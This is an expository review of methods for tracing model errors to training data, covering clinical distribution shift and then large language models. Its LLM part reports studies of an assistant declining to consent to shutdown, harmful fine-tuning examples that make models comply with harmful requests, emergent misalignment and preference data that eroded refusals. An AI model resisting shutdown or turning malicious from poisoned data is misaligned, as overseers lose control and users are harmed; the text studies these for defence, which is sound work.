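Rankings have been more useful for confirming a suspected mismatch than for revealing an unsuspected one. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) examines a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot responses. The researchers suspected that people sometimes favoured longer or more flattering responses, so they built test sets to expose each bias. Four annotators, two of them authors, then re-judged the 100 training examples ranked most harmful and 100 random ones. The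 results suggested that such biases were not uncommon in the original choices. But the researchers had chosen which biases to look for when they built the test sets.

### Could an AI model read the ranking?

An AI model could read far more training examples than a person and suggest many possible causes, but no published study appears to have tested whether AI models can find an unknown fault from an influence ranking. Two systems from 2026 come close to doing this. In one, described in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), an AI model explains in words how parts of a prompt affected a language model's answer. The tool also shows related training documents, but it selects them by similarity to the prompt rather than by influence, and the AI model's explanation covers only the prompt and the answer.

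*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) automates a different part of the work. For a model that answers questions about images, it finds the training examples that most influenced an answer and divides their influence among concepts the model has learned. For one wrong answer, the influence was concentrated on a prominent part of the image associated with the mistake. This breakdown could leave a reader with fewer features to consider, but the paper compares only one correct and one incorrect answer.

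Johnson and colleagues noted in 2023 that AI-written descriptions of groups of errors were often nonsensical. Those descriptions came from much older models, so the finding is weak evidence about current ones. Even a fluent, plausible explanation would need checking, just as people's descriptions did. A fair test would give an AI model the rankings for a set of errors without revealing the fault, then check each proposed cause on new cases. It should also include models with no planted fault, to see how often the AI model invents a cause.

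## Which mismatches leave no trace in the influential examples, and what finds them instead?

An influence ranking contains only training records, so it can't show records that the training set lacks. Other mismatches leave nothing unusual at the top of the ranking because the training records are correct and typical, but differ as a group from the target data, the cases the model now handles. Finding these mismatches requires methods that also examine the target data.

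### Missing records have no score

In the example of the four children, restoring the 20 missing healthy children would cut the loss on the healthy test child from 1.386 to 0.134. The ranking includes the four remaining children and every adult, but not the 20 children whose absence caused the error. An analyst can infer their absence only from the unusual outcomes of the four who remain.

The formula can also score a record that isn't in the training set. It estimates that adding one more healthy child would lower the test loss by 0.75 (the true figure is 0.47). CUPID uses the same property to choose among newly recorded robot demonstrations. But the analyst must first think of adding a healthy child, and the estimate can't be used to decide how many to collect. For 20 children, it predicts that the loss would fall by 15, which is more than ten times the current loss.

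Now suppose that the training data contain no children. No training example affects the weight for children, so without a penalty any value would fit equally well and the Hessian would have no inverse. A small penalty on large weights solves this by holding the weight at zero, which gives every child a predicted risk of 50% and a loss of 0.693. As before, adults have no influence on children in this model, so every training example has an influence of exactly zero on every child. The ranking then depends only on how the software orders ties.

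A real model shares some parameters between groups, which makes the ranking of influential examples look normal. Suppose children and adults share an intercept, and half of the 20,000 training adults returned to hospital. Each adult who returned has a small harmful influence, 0.00005, on the prediction for a healthy test child, and each adult who didn't return has an equally small helpful one. With more features, adults with the same diagnosis or length of stay as the child would rank highest. A reader could tell from this list that children are missing only by comparing it with the test case and noticing that nobody on it is under 10.

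Grouping errors by their influence embeddings may not help either. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* includes patients whom the data did not represent among the groups a good method should uncover. But its embeddings leave out low-curvature directions, and the loss has almost no curvature along a weight that no training example uses. In the model with separate weights, every child's embedding would be close to zero, as would the embeddings of confident, correct predictions, so the clustering could mix the two.

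### What the ranking shows for each form of mismatch

Underrepresentation of a subgroup is the easiest mismatch to see in an influence ranking, if the training data includes some of the subgroup's members, as it did in the 2017 experiment.

Covariate shift is harder to recognise. Suppose readmission risk barely changes with age until 70 and then climbs steeply. A logistic regression trained mostly on younger patients would learn a nearly flat line and underestimate the risk for 80-year-olds. The most influential training patients would probably be the oldest ones, perhaps in their late sixties, with accurate records and ordinary outcomes. The only clue would be that they are younger than the misclassified patients.

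Under label shift, the cause of the errors is spread across a whole class of training examples. An intercept-only model might be trained on 10,000 patients who returned to hospital and 10,000 who did not, then used where only 9% return. To match that rate by deletion, an analyst would have to remove about 9,000 of the patients who returned, but each of them has the same harmful score, 0.00005, as the 1,000 or so who should stay. Adding up the scores by outcome shows that readmitted patients as a group contribute to the false alarms, but that would be true of any model's false alarms. The analyst also needs to know how often patients return in the target hospital.

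Concept shift can leave the influence ranking looking normal. In the earlier example, a hospital starts sending nurses to visit heart patients at home. The records that push its model towards false alarms belong to heart patients who came back to the hospital before the visits began. These records were correct when the hospital made them, and there may be thousands of them. The influence formula uses only a record's features and label, so two identical records from before and after the change get identical scores. If the training data cover both periods, comparing the outcomes of influential patients by date could reveal the change, but training data that end before the visits began contain no evidence of it.

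*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes changes in when hospitals record information about a patient and what they record. Such a change acts as both covariate shift and concept shift, and a model can fail even when the patients and their outcomes stay the same. The cause may be the new hospital's procedures, which no training record describes.

### Errors without labels, and errors that no data would fix

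An influence score is computed from the loss on a test example, so it requires that example's true outcome. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that outcomes for deployed models are often delayed or missing.

The observed outcomes can be a biased sample. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) studies cases where an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone observes, as when only patients whom a doctor sends for a test get a diagnosis. Tracing the known errors would then give no information about patients who never had the test. The paper's method estimates a model's average loss at a new hospital before anyone there has collected outcomes. It uses labelled patients from the old hospital, giving more weight to those who resemble the new hospital's patients and to those of a kind that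 doctors rarely test. On intensive-care records, it tracked the true loss more closely than methods that corrected only for the difference between patient populations or only for selective testing. (The paper's "influence function" corrects the bias of an average and doesn't score training examples.) The method assumes that patients with the same record have the same risk at both hospitals and that the old hospital has seen every kind of patient found at the new one, so it can't detect concept shift or a missing subgroup.

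Other errors come from the task itself. Even with all 24 children in the training data, the simplified model misclassifies every child who returns, with a loss of 2.08. More children with the same record would not change this, because the model has no other information about them. More examples would also not help a model that is too simple for the pattern it has to learn.

A new population can also be harder to predict. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) simulates this by comparing a predictor trained on the old population with an ideal one built from the new population's exact distribution. Even the ideal predictor's accuracy changes as the population shifts, so part of a fall in performance may not come from the training data. The practical check is to train a model on the target hospital's records, if there are enough, and see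 whether that model makes the same errors.

### Error rates by subgroup

The simplest alternative is a table of error rates by category. In the 2017 experiment, a table by age would have exposed the errors among children. Such a table needs labelled target data, as influence scores do, but it can reveal errors in a group missing from the training data because it is calculated from the target patients. If every child in the target data is misclassified, the table shows a 100% error rate for children, whether the model was trained on 24 children or none.

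Small groups are the main difficulty. If 24 in 20,000 patients are children, a hospital would need outcomes for about 25,000 patients to include 30 children. Even then, an observed error rate of 50% would have a standard error of nine percentage points. Collecting outcomes specifically for children would be much quicker, but someone would first have to suspect that the model does poorly on them.

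*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that searches for the affected groups automatically. The user sets how large a group and how large a loss of accuracy must be to matter. SHIFT uses one part of the data to find the group that seems to have lost the most accuracy, and the rest to test whether the loss is real, so that it doesn't report a chance pattern as a finding. It runs separate tests for losses due to a changed mix of inputs and losses due to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. If either test finds a group, SHIFT checks which features could account for the loss.

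Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a readmission model trained at an academic hospital and moved to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves patients with little or no insurance. The data covered 27 features and about 7,000 patients from each hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in one group that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. For both kinds of change, the number of emergency department visits best explained the losses. The researchers suspected that the feature's definition might differ, and found that the two hospitals had extracted it from their records in different ways. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the test for a changed mix of inputs no longer found a group with a significant loss.

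Nobody had planted this fault, so it is stronger evidence than most of the influence experiments provide. An influence ranking would probably have missed it, because the training hospital's records were consistent with each other and the most influential ones would have looked correct by that hospital's definition. But Singh and colleagues did not calculate influence scores for comparison.

SHIFT also has limits. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each population, it detected a changed mix of inputs within one group in 94% of trials, but a changed relation between inputs and outcomes in only 56%. The better of two general-purpose tests detected these in 46% and 26% of trials. The smallest group SHIFT looked for in these simulations was 5% of the population, about 40 times the share of children in the readmission data.

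### Comparing the inputs without any outcomes

A hospital that has no outcomes yet can still compare the new patients' records with the training records. A two-sample test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both sets came from the same distribution. For a single feature, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of patients at or below each value in the two sets and measures the largest gap. With many features, some gaps will look large by chance, so the usual correction divides the significance threshold by the number of features.

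Such a test could have detected the deletion of children from the training data. Suppose 24 of 20,000 target patients are children, compared with 4 of 20,000 training patients. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0002, below the threshold of 0.0004 corrected for 127 features. With only 5,000 target patients, about six of them children, the p-value would be 0.006 and the test would miss the difference.

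Images have too many pixels for this approach to work well directly. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of condensing images before testing them. They altered images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 by, for example, adding noise, rotating them or removing part of one category. The best method overall ran a separate test on each of the probabilities that the trained classifier assigned to the categories. They also tried a domain classifier, a second model that learns to tell training inputs from target inputs. If it does better than chance on inputs it has not seen, the two sets differ. These are the shares of shifts that three of the methods detected:

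| Target images available | Classifier's probabilities | Raw pixels | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | 67% |

Small changes were much harder to detect than these averages suggest. When the researchers removed images of one category, the best method detected the change in only 7% of trials with 100 target images and 70% with 10,000.

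Unlike an influence ranking, the domain classifier can list cases from a group that is missing from the training data, because it ranks the *target* cases by how confidently it assigns them to the target population. If children are common in the new hospital and absent from the training data, they should come first. A reader still has to work out what the top cases have in common.

A detected difference may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found that MNIST's training and test images differ significantly because the handwritten 6s lean at slightly different angles, with no worrying effect on accuracy. They also trained a classifier on photographs of objects from half of the viewing angles and tested it on the other half. Their tests for differences detected the change, but the classifier remained as reliable as before. To check for harm, they suggest labelling only the target cases that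 the domain classifier ranks as most unusual and measuring the original model's accuracy on those. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the examples.

The opposite failure is more serious. If heart patients' records, which are the model's inputs, look the same as before but fewer of the patients return to hospital, no test on those inputs will detect the change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) states that tests for covariate shift assume a stable relation between inputs and outcomes.

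Evidence on medical data is encouraging but mostly comes from simulated shifts. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study based on 186,266 photographs of the retina, concludes that effective tools exist for detecting clinically relevant shifts. It recommends testing these tools on real shifts from a deployed system's past before relying on them. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) go beyond detection and use existing tests to identify whether the disease has become more or less common, the images have changed, or both.

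### Estimating how common each outcome has become

Label shift is unusual because one can measure it without new outcomes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia model that flags about 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. Since the model is the same, the increase must come from a change in the patients. If people with pneumonia still look the same on an X-ray as they did before, and so do people without it, one can work out from the number of flags how common pneumonia has become.

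Suppose that a readmission model flags 80% of patients who return and 30% of those who don't, measured on held-out training data. At a new hospital it flags 34.5% of patients. If *q* is the share who will return, then

0.8*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.345,

so *q* is 9%. With more than two outcomes, the same reasoning gives a set of equations,

*w* = *C*⁻¹μ,

where μ lists how often the model predicts each outcome in the target data, and *C* is the confusion matrix, which records how often each prediction occurs together with each true outcome in the training population. Each entry of *w* is the ratio of an outcome's new frequency to its old one. In a balanced training set, the weights here would be 0.09/0.5 = 0.18 for patients who returned and 0.91/0.5 = 1.82 for the others. Retraining with these weights corrects the model.

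The model must separate the outcomes, even if it isn't very accurate. With 1,000 new patients, the estimate of 9% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A weaker model that flags 40% of patients who return and 30% of those who don't would have a standard error of about 15 points, making the estimate nearly useless. Readmission models are often that weak. The training data must also include every outcome that occurs in the target population.

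On MNIST images with simulated label shift, this method detected the shift almost as well as a test that used the true labels. Its estimates were also more accurate than those of the leading alternative, which could not handle more than about 8,000 examples. Lipton and colleagues warn that correcting a model when no shift has occurred may make it worse, so the test should come first.

The calculation assumes that only the frequency of the outcomes has changed, but it will produce a figure even when that is false. If the new hospital's patients are older and the model flags older people more often, the method will overestimate how many will return. Lipton and colleagues suggest applying the weights to the training data and testing whether the inputs then match the target data. If they still differ, something else has changed.

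Class frequencies can differ extremely between medical datasets. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* covers 30 medical classification tasks, and its abstract reports that ignoring such differences has severe consequences for the predicted probabilities, the choice of threshold and the measurement of performance. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested a model on data from three sources. The mass was malignant in 36 of 78 cases from Duke University, 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 from iCAD. A model that called every mass malignant would be 99.6% accurate on the iCAD data and 26% accurate on the Emory data.

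### Dividing a drop in performance among its causes

Once a hospital has some labelled target data, it can estimate how much of a drop in performance each kind of change explains. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this by comparing the training and target populations on the cases they have in common.

Let *P* be the training population and *Q* the target population. For cases with features *x*, let *R*_P(*x*) and *R*_Q(*x*) be the model's average loss in each. A third, artificial population *S* gives most weight to cases that are common in both. The rise in average loss from *P* to *Q* is then the sum of three terms:

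1. The average of *R*_P over *S* minus its average over *P*. This is large if the cases that the populations share were already harder than average in training.
2. The average of *R*_Q − *R*_P over *S*. This is large if similar cases now have different outcomes, as in concept shift.
3. The average of *R*_Q over *Q* minus its average over *S*. This is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training.

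A domain classifier supplies the weights for *S*, since shared cases are the ones it can't confidently assign to either population. There must be enough target data to measure performance, but there need not be enough to train a new model.

The paper's census experiments show how the terms can guide a repair. A model that predicts who has a job was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had left out education, which differs between the states, and the method attributed much of the drop in accuracy to the second term. Adding education as a feature raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Another model was trained only on people aged 25 or under. The method attributed its drop in accuracy on the general population mainly to the third term, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely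 overrepresented in the training data, the first term was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

Missing data affect the third term. If the training data contain no children, neither does *S*, so the whole loss on children counts towards that term. But the terms are averages over all patients, and children are so few that misclassifying all of them would change overall accuracy by at most 0.12 percentage points.

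The terms can also mislead readers about how the mismatch arose. In the example of the four children, comparing the populations would suggest that the relation between age and readmission had changed, although the only change was that records were deleted. Similarly, Ulichney and Coston point out that outcomes hidden by past decisions can create the appearance of concept shift.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides the loss more finely. Its method requires a causal graph, a diagram showing which variables affect which others. The distribution of each variable, given its causes, could have changed between the populations. The method reweights the training data to estimate how the model would perform if only some of these distributions had changed. The share of the loss it assigns to a change in age, for example, is that change's Shapley value, which is the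 extra loss from adding the change, averaged over every order in which the changes could be added.

The researchers tested this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on data from hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to hospitals in the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, and used only 250 patients from the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in error to age. Collecting data on more older patients from the Midwest and retraining then reduced the performance gap by 36.6%, which was better than retraining on the 250 patients or on both sets combined. However, the researchers knew about the age difference in advance and chose the causal graph using earlier research on the same records.

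The graph matters because the data alone can't always identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues show that a change in the inputs and a change in the frequency of outcomes can produce exactly the same drop in performance. Their method also requires every kind of target case to occur in the training data, because reweighting examples of adults can't supply missing examples of children. Finding a missing subgroup therefore requires Cai and colleagues' method or a plain table of errors.

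Correctly separating changes in the inputs from changes in the outcomes may still not show what to repair, because the inputs can change because of new patients or a fault in the software that prepares the data. Leest and colleagues reproduce both kinds of input change on older data with known outcomes, then estimate the model's current accuracy and how much repairing the software would help. In experiments with simulated faults, treating the two sources separately generally improved both estimates.

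### Choosing a tool

| Question | Tool | Target outcomes needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which training records push the model towards these errors? | Influence scores | Yes, for the errors | Missing records and faults in the target data |
| Which patients does the model fail? | Error rates by subgroup, or SHIFT | Yes | Groups with few labelled cases |
| Do the new inputs differ from the training inputs? | Two-sample test | No | Concept shift, and whether the difference does harm |
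| Which new cases are unlike the training data? | Domain classifier | No, or a few to check for harm | Concept shift |
| How common is each outcome now? | Label-shift estimation | No | Wrong if patients with the same outcome look different |
| Is the loss due to new kinds of case or to changed outcomes? | The three-term method of Cai and colleagues | Yes | Small groups |
| Which variable's change caused the loss? | The causal-graph method of Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Cases that never occur in training |
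| Would a model trained on local data do better? | Retraining on target data | Yes, many | The reason for any improvement |

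## Does the approach work for large language models?

Researchers have traced some unwanted behaviours of large language models to particular training data, and reduced those behaviours by removing the data. For other behaviours, removing the examples chosen by attribution methods has worked no better than removing random examples. Some of the most successful methods compare the model's internal activity on different texts instead of using influence functions.

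### What changes with a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its errors are often unwanted outputs, such as a false statement or help with a harmful request, and there may be no single correct answer to compare them with. Researchers therefore usually trace the output itself. If the model answers a prompt *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss on that answer is

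−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

and the influence formula works as before. A training example that supports the answer lowers this loss. In the terms used so far it is "helpful" to the answer, although it is the example a developer would want to remove.

Training also has several stages. Pretraining teaches the model to continue text from an enormous corpus. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example conversations, and preference training uses pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. An unwanted behaviour can come from any stage, but an influence calculation normally covers only one.

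Domain mismatch is harder to define for large language models. Users can ask a chatbot anything, so there is no single target distribution to compare with the training data. A developer usually starts from one behaviour and tries to find which part of the data produced it.

### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions at this scale, using their EK-FAC scores. In one test, they traced an answer in which an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down back to passages in the training data. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages included stories about a lonely computer named Hal and a man struggling to survive in a desert.

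Even in the large models, a training passage's influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases. The influence on a typical output was spread over many passages, though a few had much more than the rest.

These results can't show that removing the top passages would have changed the answers. Grosse and colleagues compared their scores with the proximal Bregman response function and did not retrain the models. They also ignored fine-tuning, although the assistant that gave the shutdown answer was fine-tuned.

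A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the method on fine-tuning data with a known fault. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20 harmful examples mixed with a varying number of ordinary ones. The model then complied with about 90% of harmful test requests, compared with 0.5% after training on ordinary examples alone, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible for the increase.

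When half the examples were harmful, the example LiSSA ranked highest was harmful in 95% of tests. When only 8% were harmful, this fell to 0.3%, which is worse than choosing at random. On a second model, Mistral, the rate was 21%, which is still poor. A simpler method, choosing the training example whose internal representation was most similar to the test example's, succeeded at least 96% of the time on both models. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to errors in the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

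### Removing a property and then looking for it

*Under the Influence*, by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, describes a more careful test for pretraining. The researchers chose a property of text, such as a grammatical construction, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus with all sentences containing that property removed. If the first model preferred a correct sentence to an incorrect one and the second did not, they concluded that the first had learned the preference from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence scores for the first model ranked those sentences highly.

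The four grammatical properties were:

- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars")
- words such as "anymore" that need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore")
- the order of words in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?")
- reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself")

The models were small, with at most 356 million parameters, and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers tested three approximations. GradSim leaves out the Hessian, TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and K-FAC is EK-FAC without its final correction. The ranking used the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on the incorrect one. The last three columns give the share of the ten top-ranked training sentences that had the property, for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

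| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words that need a negative | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

Apart from BM25, no method did better than K-FAC on any of the four properties. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It did better than K-FAC on reflexives, which it recovered perfectly, equally well on questions, and worse on the other two properties.

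The amount of training data made only a modest difference to recovery, except for reflexives, where K-FAC did much better with the smaller datasets. But with 68 million tokens, the model was slightly more accurate on reflexives after the removal (61.7%) than before it (58.1%), so it had apparently learned little from the sentences that the scores recovered so well. At 5.6 billion tokens, the scores for reflexives and questions recovered the property almost as often when the removal hadn't changed the model's preference as when it had. High recovery therefore seems to depend partly on shared wording, whether or not the model learned from it.

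Facts were harder to trace. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with other sentences about the less common names. For a model trained on a general corpus, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts, and for one trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC, and both beat BM25. For the Wikipedia model, two thirds of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one part of the fact.

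Some of these failures may come from the test itself. After the removal, the Wikipedia model lost 261 facts but gained 158 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some of the gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, a model trained without any mention of Warsaw is less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But the two models were also trained on their data in different orders, and random differences between training runs would produce equal numbers of losses and gains. More than half of the lost facts could therefore be unrelated to the removed sentences, and the scores could not be expected to trace those facts to them.

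Many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues describe a concurrent study of 15 grammatical patterns. In that study, removing influential sentences of this indirect kind lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random.

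For reflexives and words that need a negative, the scores recovered far fewer of the relevant sentences without the comparison with an incorrect sentence. Someone investigating an unwanted output could make a similar comparison by writing down the answer the model should have given and looking for training examples that favour the actual answer over it. The study didn't test this, since it traced correct preferences rather than errors.

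### Scoring a concept instead of an answer

If influence scores follow the wording of one answer, another option is to stop tracing the answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace a trait such as flattery or malice. Their method uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it reads and writes. Researchers can often find a direction **v** in these numbers along which responses with a trait differ from responses without it. If *a*(*x*) is the model's activation on a test input, then **v** · *a*(*x*) measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence puts the gradient of that measure where the gradient of the test loss used to be:

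∇(**v** · *a*(*x*_test))ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated topics. They built four datasets in which half the examples were bad, ranked the examples, removed some and retrained. Another AI model scored the resulting models for malice from 0 to 100. Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the score for every dataset, and ranking with Concept Influence worked better than ranking with ordinary influence functions. Training only on the top-ranked 10% to 20% could produce a more malicious model than training on everything. With insecure code, it raised the score from about 1 to about 10.

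The calculation is no faster than an ordinary influence function. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignoring how the parameters connect the two inputs roughly reduces it to a much simpler score, the difference along **v** between the training response and the response the model would have given anyway. Leaving out the model's own response simplifies the score further. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, the first shortcut took 142 seconds, and the second took 57.

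The shortcuts worked well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as with malicious opinions. They became unreliable when the two differed greatly, and the fastest one sometimes failed completely on a dataset of maths problems with mistakes in the solutions. This weakness matters for diagnosing a mismatch, because the data responsible for an error may look nothing like the error. The full method performed better in these cases, presumably because it still uses the gradients.

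Concepts can also help people interpret the ranking. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by features that a sparse autoencoder (a network that separates activations into more interpretable parts) found in them. For one violent answer, ordinary influence pointed to groups about legal terms and tax relief, which matched incidental phrases in the answer. Concept Influence pointed to criminality and conspiracy theories. This is one example, but it addresses the difficulty of seeing what influential examples have in common.

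### A behaviour traced to preference data

All the bad data in those experiments were planted. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a study from the interpretability research company Goodfire, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced an unintended fault in OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers published the training data and intermediate versions. After preference training, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with certain harmful requests that it had refused before.

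Their method compares activations and is not an influence function. It uses no gradients and does not estimate what would happen if an example were removed. It has four steps:

1. Collect prompts that the model refused before preference training and complied with afterwards.
2. Run both responses through the earlier model and subtract the activations of the refusal from those of the harmful answer. The average of these differences over 150 prompts represents the change in behaviour.
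3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, subtract the activations of the rejected response from those of the accepted one. This represents what the pair teaches.
4. Rank the pairs by how closely the second difference points in the same direction as the first.

In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri then repeated the preference training on modified data and tested the models on 120 new prompts. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63% without hurting performance in mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs cut harmful responses by 78% but slightly reduced performance in mathematics.

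Removing the pairs gives better evidence about the cause than switching their labels. Switching adds thousands of examples in which refusing is the right choice, and these would probably make the model refuse more often even if the original pairs had been harmless. The result of the switch is consistent with the suspicion that the pairs were mislabelled, but can't confirm it.

At this level of removal, the method beat both LESS, a gradient-based approximation of influence adapted here to preference data, and an AI judge that compared the toxicity of the two responses. Both alternatives did better at the smallest removal tested. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the method, $320 with LESS, and $500 with the AI judge. Because LESS is an approximation, the result doesn't show how a more accurate influence function would have done.

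The largest improvement came from filtering the data by source. Twenty AI models had written the responses in the data, and removing those from the four most problematic models cut harmful responses by 84%, again without a loss in mathematics performance. A fault concentrated in a few sources resembles the kind of mismatch a hospital might find in its records, and it is easier to act on than a list of 30,000 pairs.

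Xiao and Aranguri also looked for problems without specifying one in advance. They compared random user prompts with random preference pairs and clustered the similarities. One cluster contained harmful requests that the model had begun to accept, along with the preference pairs that encouraged it to accept them. They don't claim that the clusters alone would have led them to the specific behaviour they had studied, but a developer who saw this cluster would have had good reason to investigate.

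### Filtering that did no better than chance

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum from July 2026, reports much less success. Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours that became more common when they fine-tuned OLMo 3, a later model in the same family:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks
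- leaning towards liberal politics
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They fine-tuned the model on 25,000 conversations, a 1% sample of the original data, and trained only a small set of added parameters to save computation. They ranked the conversations for each behaviour using four methods: EK-FAC, a probe (a classifier trained on activations), a comparison of activations, and an AI judge that read every conversation. They then removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% and repeated the fine-tuning. With 10% removed, refusal was the only behaviour for which any method reliably beat random removal. Removing 25% gave similar results.

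Two other results suggest that a poor ranking was not the only problem. Training only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, still produced most of the behaviours, though some were weaker and refusal did not increase. Deleting all the bold formatting from the training data did not make the model use bold less often.

Rosser and Lee also checked their methods on data with a known fault. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method removed half the data:

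| Method | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The probe and the judge worked well, so their failure on the broader behaviours needs another explanation. EK-FAC's small lead over random removal could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 800 answers. Influence functions did worse here than in Kowal and colleagues' study, which used similar data. The two studies differed in their models, bad data and test questions, and nobody has worked out which of these differences mattered.

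Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The fine-tuning data may teach the behaviours through weak signals spread over nearly all the conversations, or the model may already have learned them as part of an assistant persona that almost any conversation can bring out. They favour the second explanation because OLMo 3 had already trained on conversations and worked solutions in a stage before fine-tuning. Starting the model's answers with the word "Okay" before fine-tuning was enough to bring it closer to the fine-tuned model on every behaviour except refusal. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version that had not been through that earlier stage.

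The authors partly acknowledge a weakness in their measurements. The model gave usable assistant-like answers only 14.5% of the time before their fine-tuning and 49% afterwards, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. Some of the apparent change in behaviour was therefore the model learning to answer at all. In one case, the retrained model failed to become an assistant, which made it look as if filtering had removed the references to ethical frameworks.

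In a comment on the post, one reader reported a quick replication, done with the AI model Claude, in which removing bold text from the right training data did reduce the model's use of bold. The model already used bold in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment, and the reader warned that the new figures might be wrong too. Another reader pointed to Phantom Transfer, an experiment in which a model picked up a preference even after researchers had removed every example that seemed to express it. That reader suspected that features which strengthen a whole persona are scattered through the text in ways people can't interpret. One of the post's authors was less convinced and suggested that an expert might find a slight bias in each document. The authors also accepted that their results provide no evidence about filtering pretraining data.

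### What makes a behaviour traceable

One difference between these cases is when the model learned the behaviour. OLMo 2 refused the harmful requests before preference training and accepted them afterwards, so the search covered the right data. Many of the OLMo 3 behaviours probably came from earlier stages, in which case ranking the fine-tuning conversations could not have found their source. A developer can check this before ranking the conversations, by testing the model before and after each stage and by training it on an unrelated part of the data. If training on coding problems alone produces the behaviour, deleting a selection of conversations is unlikely to prevent it.

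Removing influential examples also has little effect when many others encourage the same behavior. Suppose that 20,000 of 25,000 training answers use bold text and a model learns to use it at the same rate, 80%. Removing 2,500 of the answers with bold text leaves 17,500 out of 22,500, or 78%, so even a perfect ranking would barely change the model's behavior. The effect on the harmful requests was probably larger because the pairs that caused the behavior were a small part of the data and many other pairs taught the opposite.

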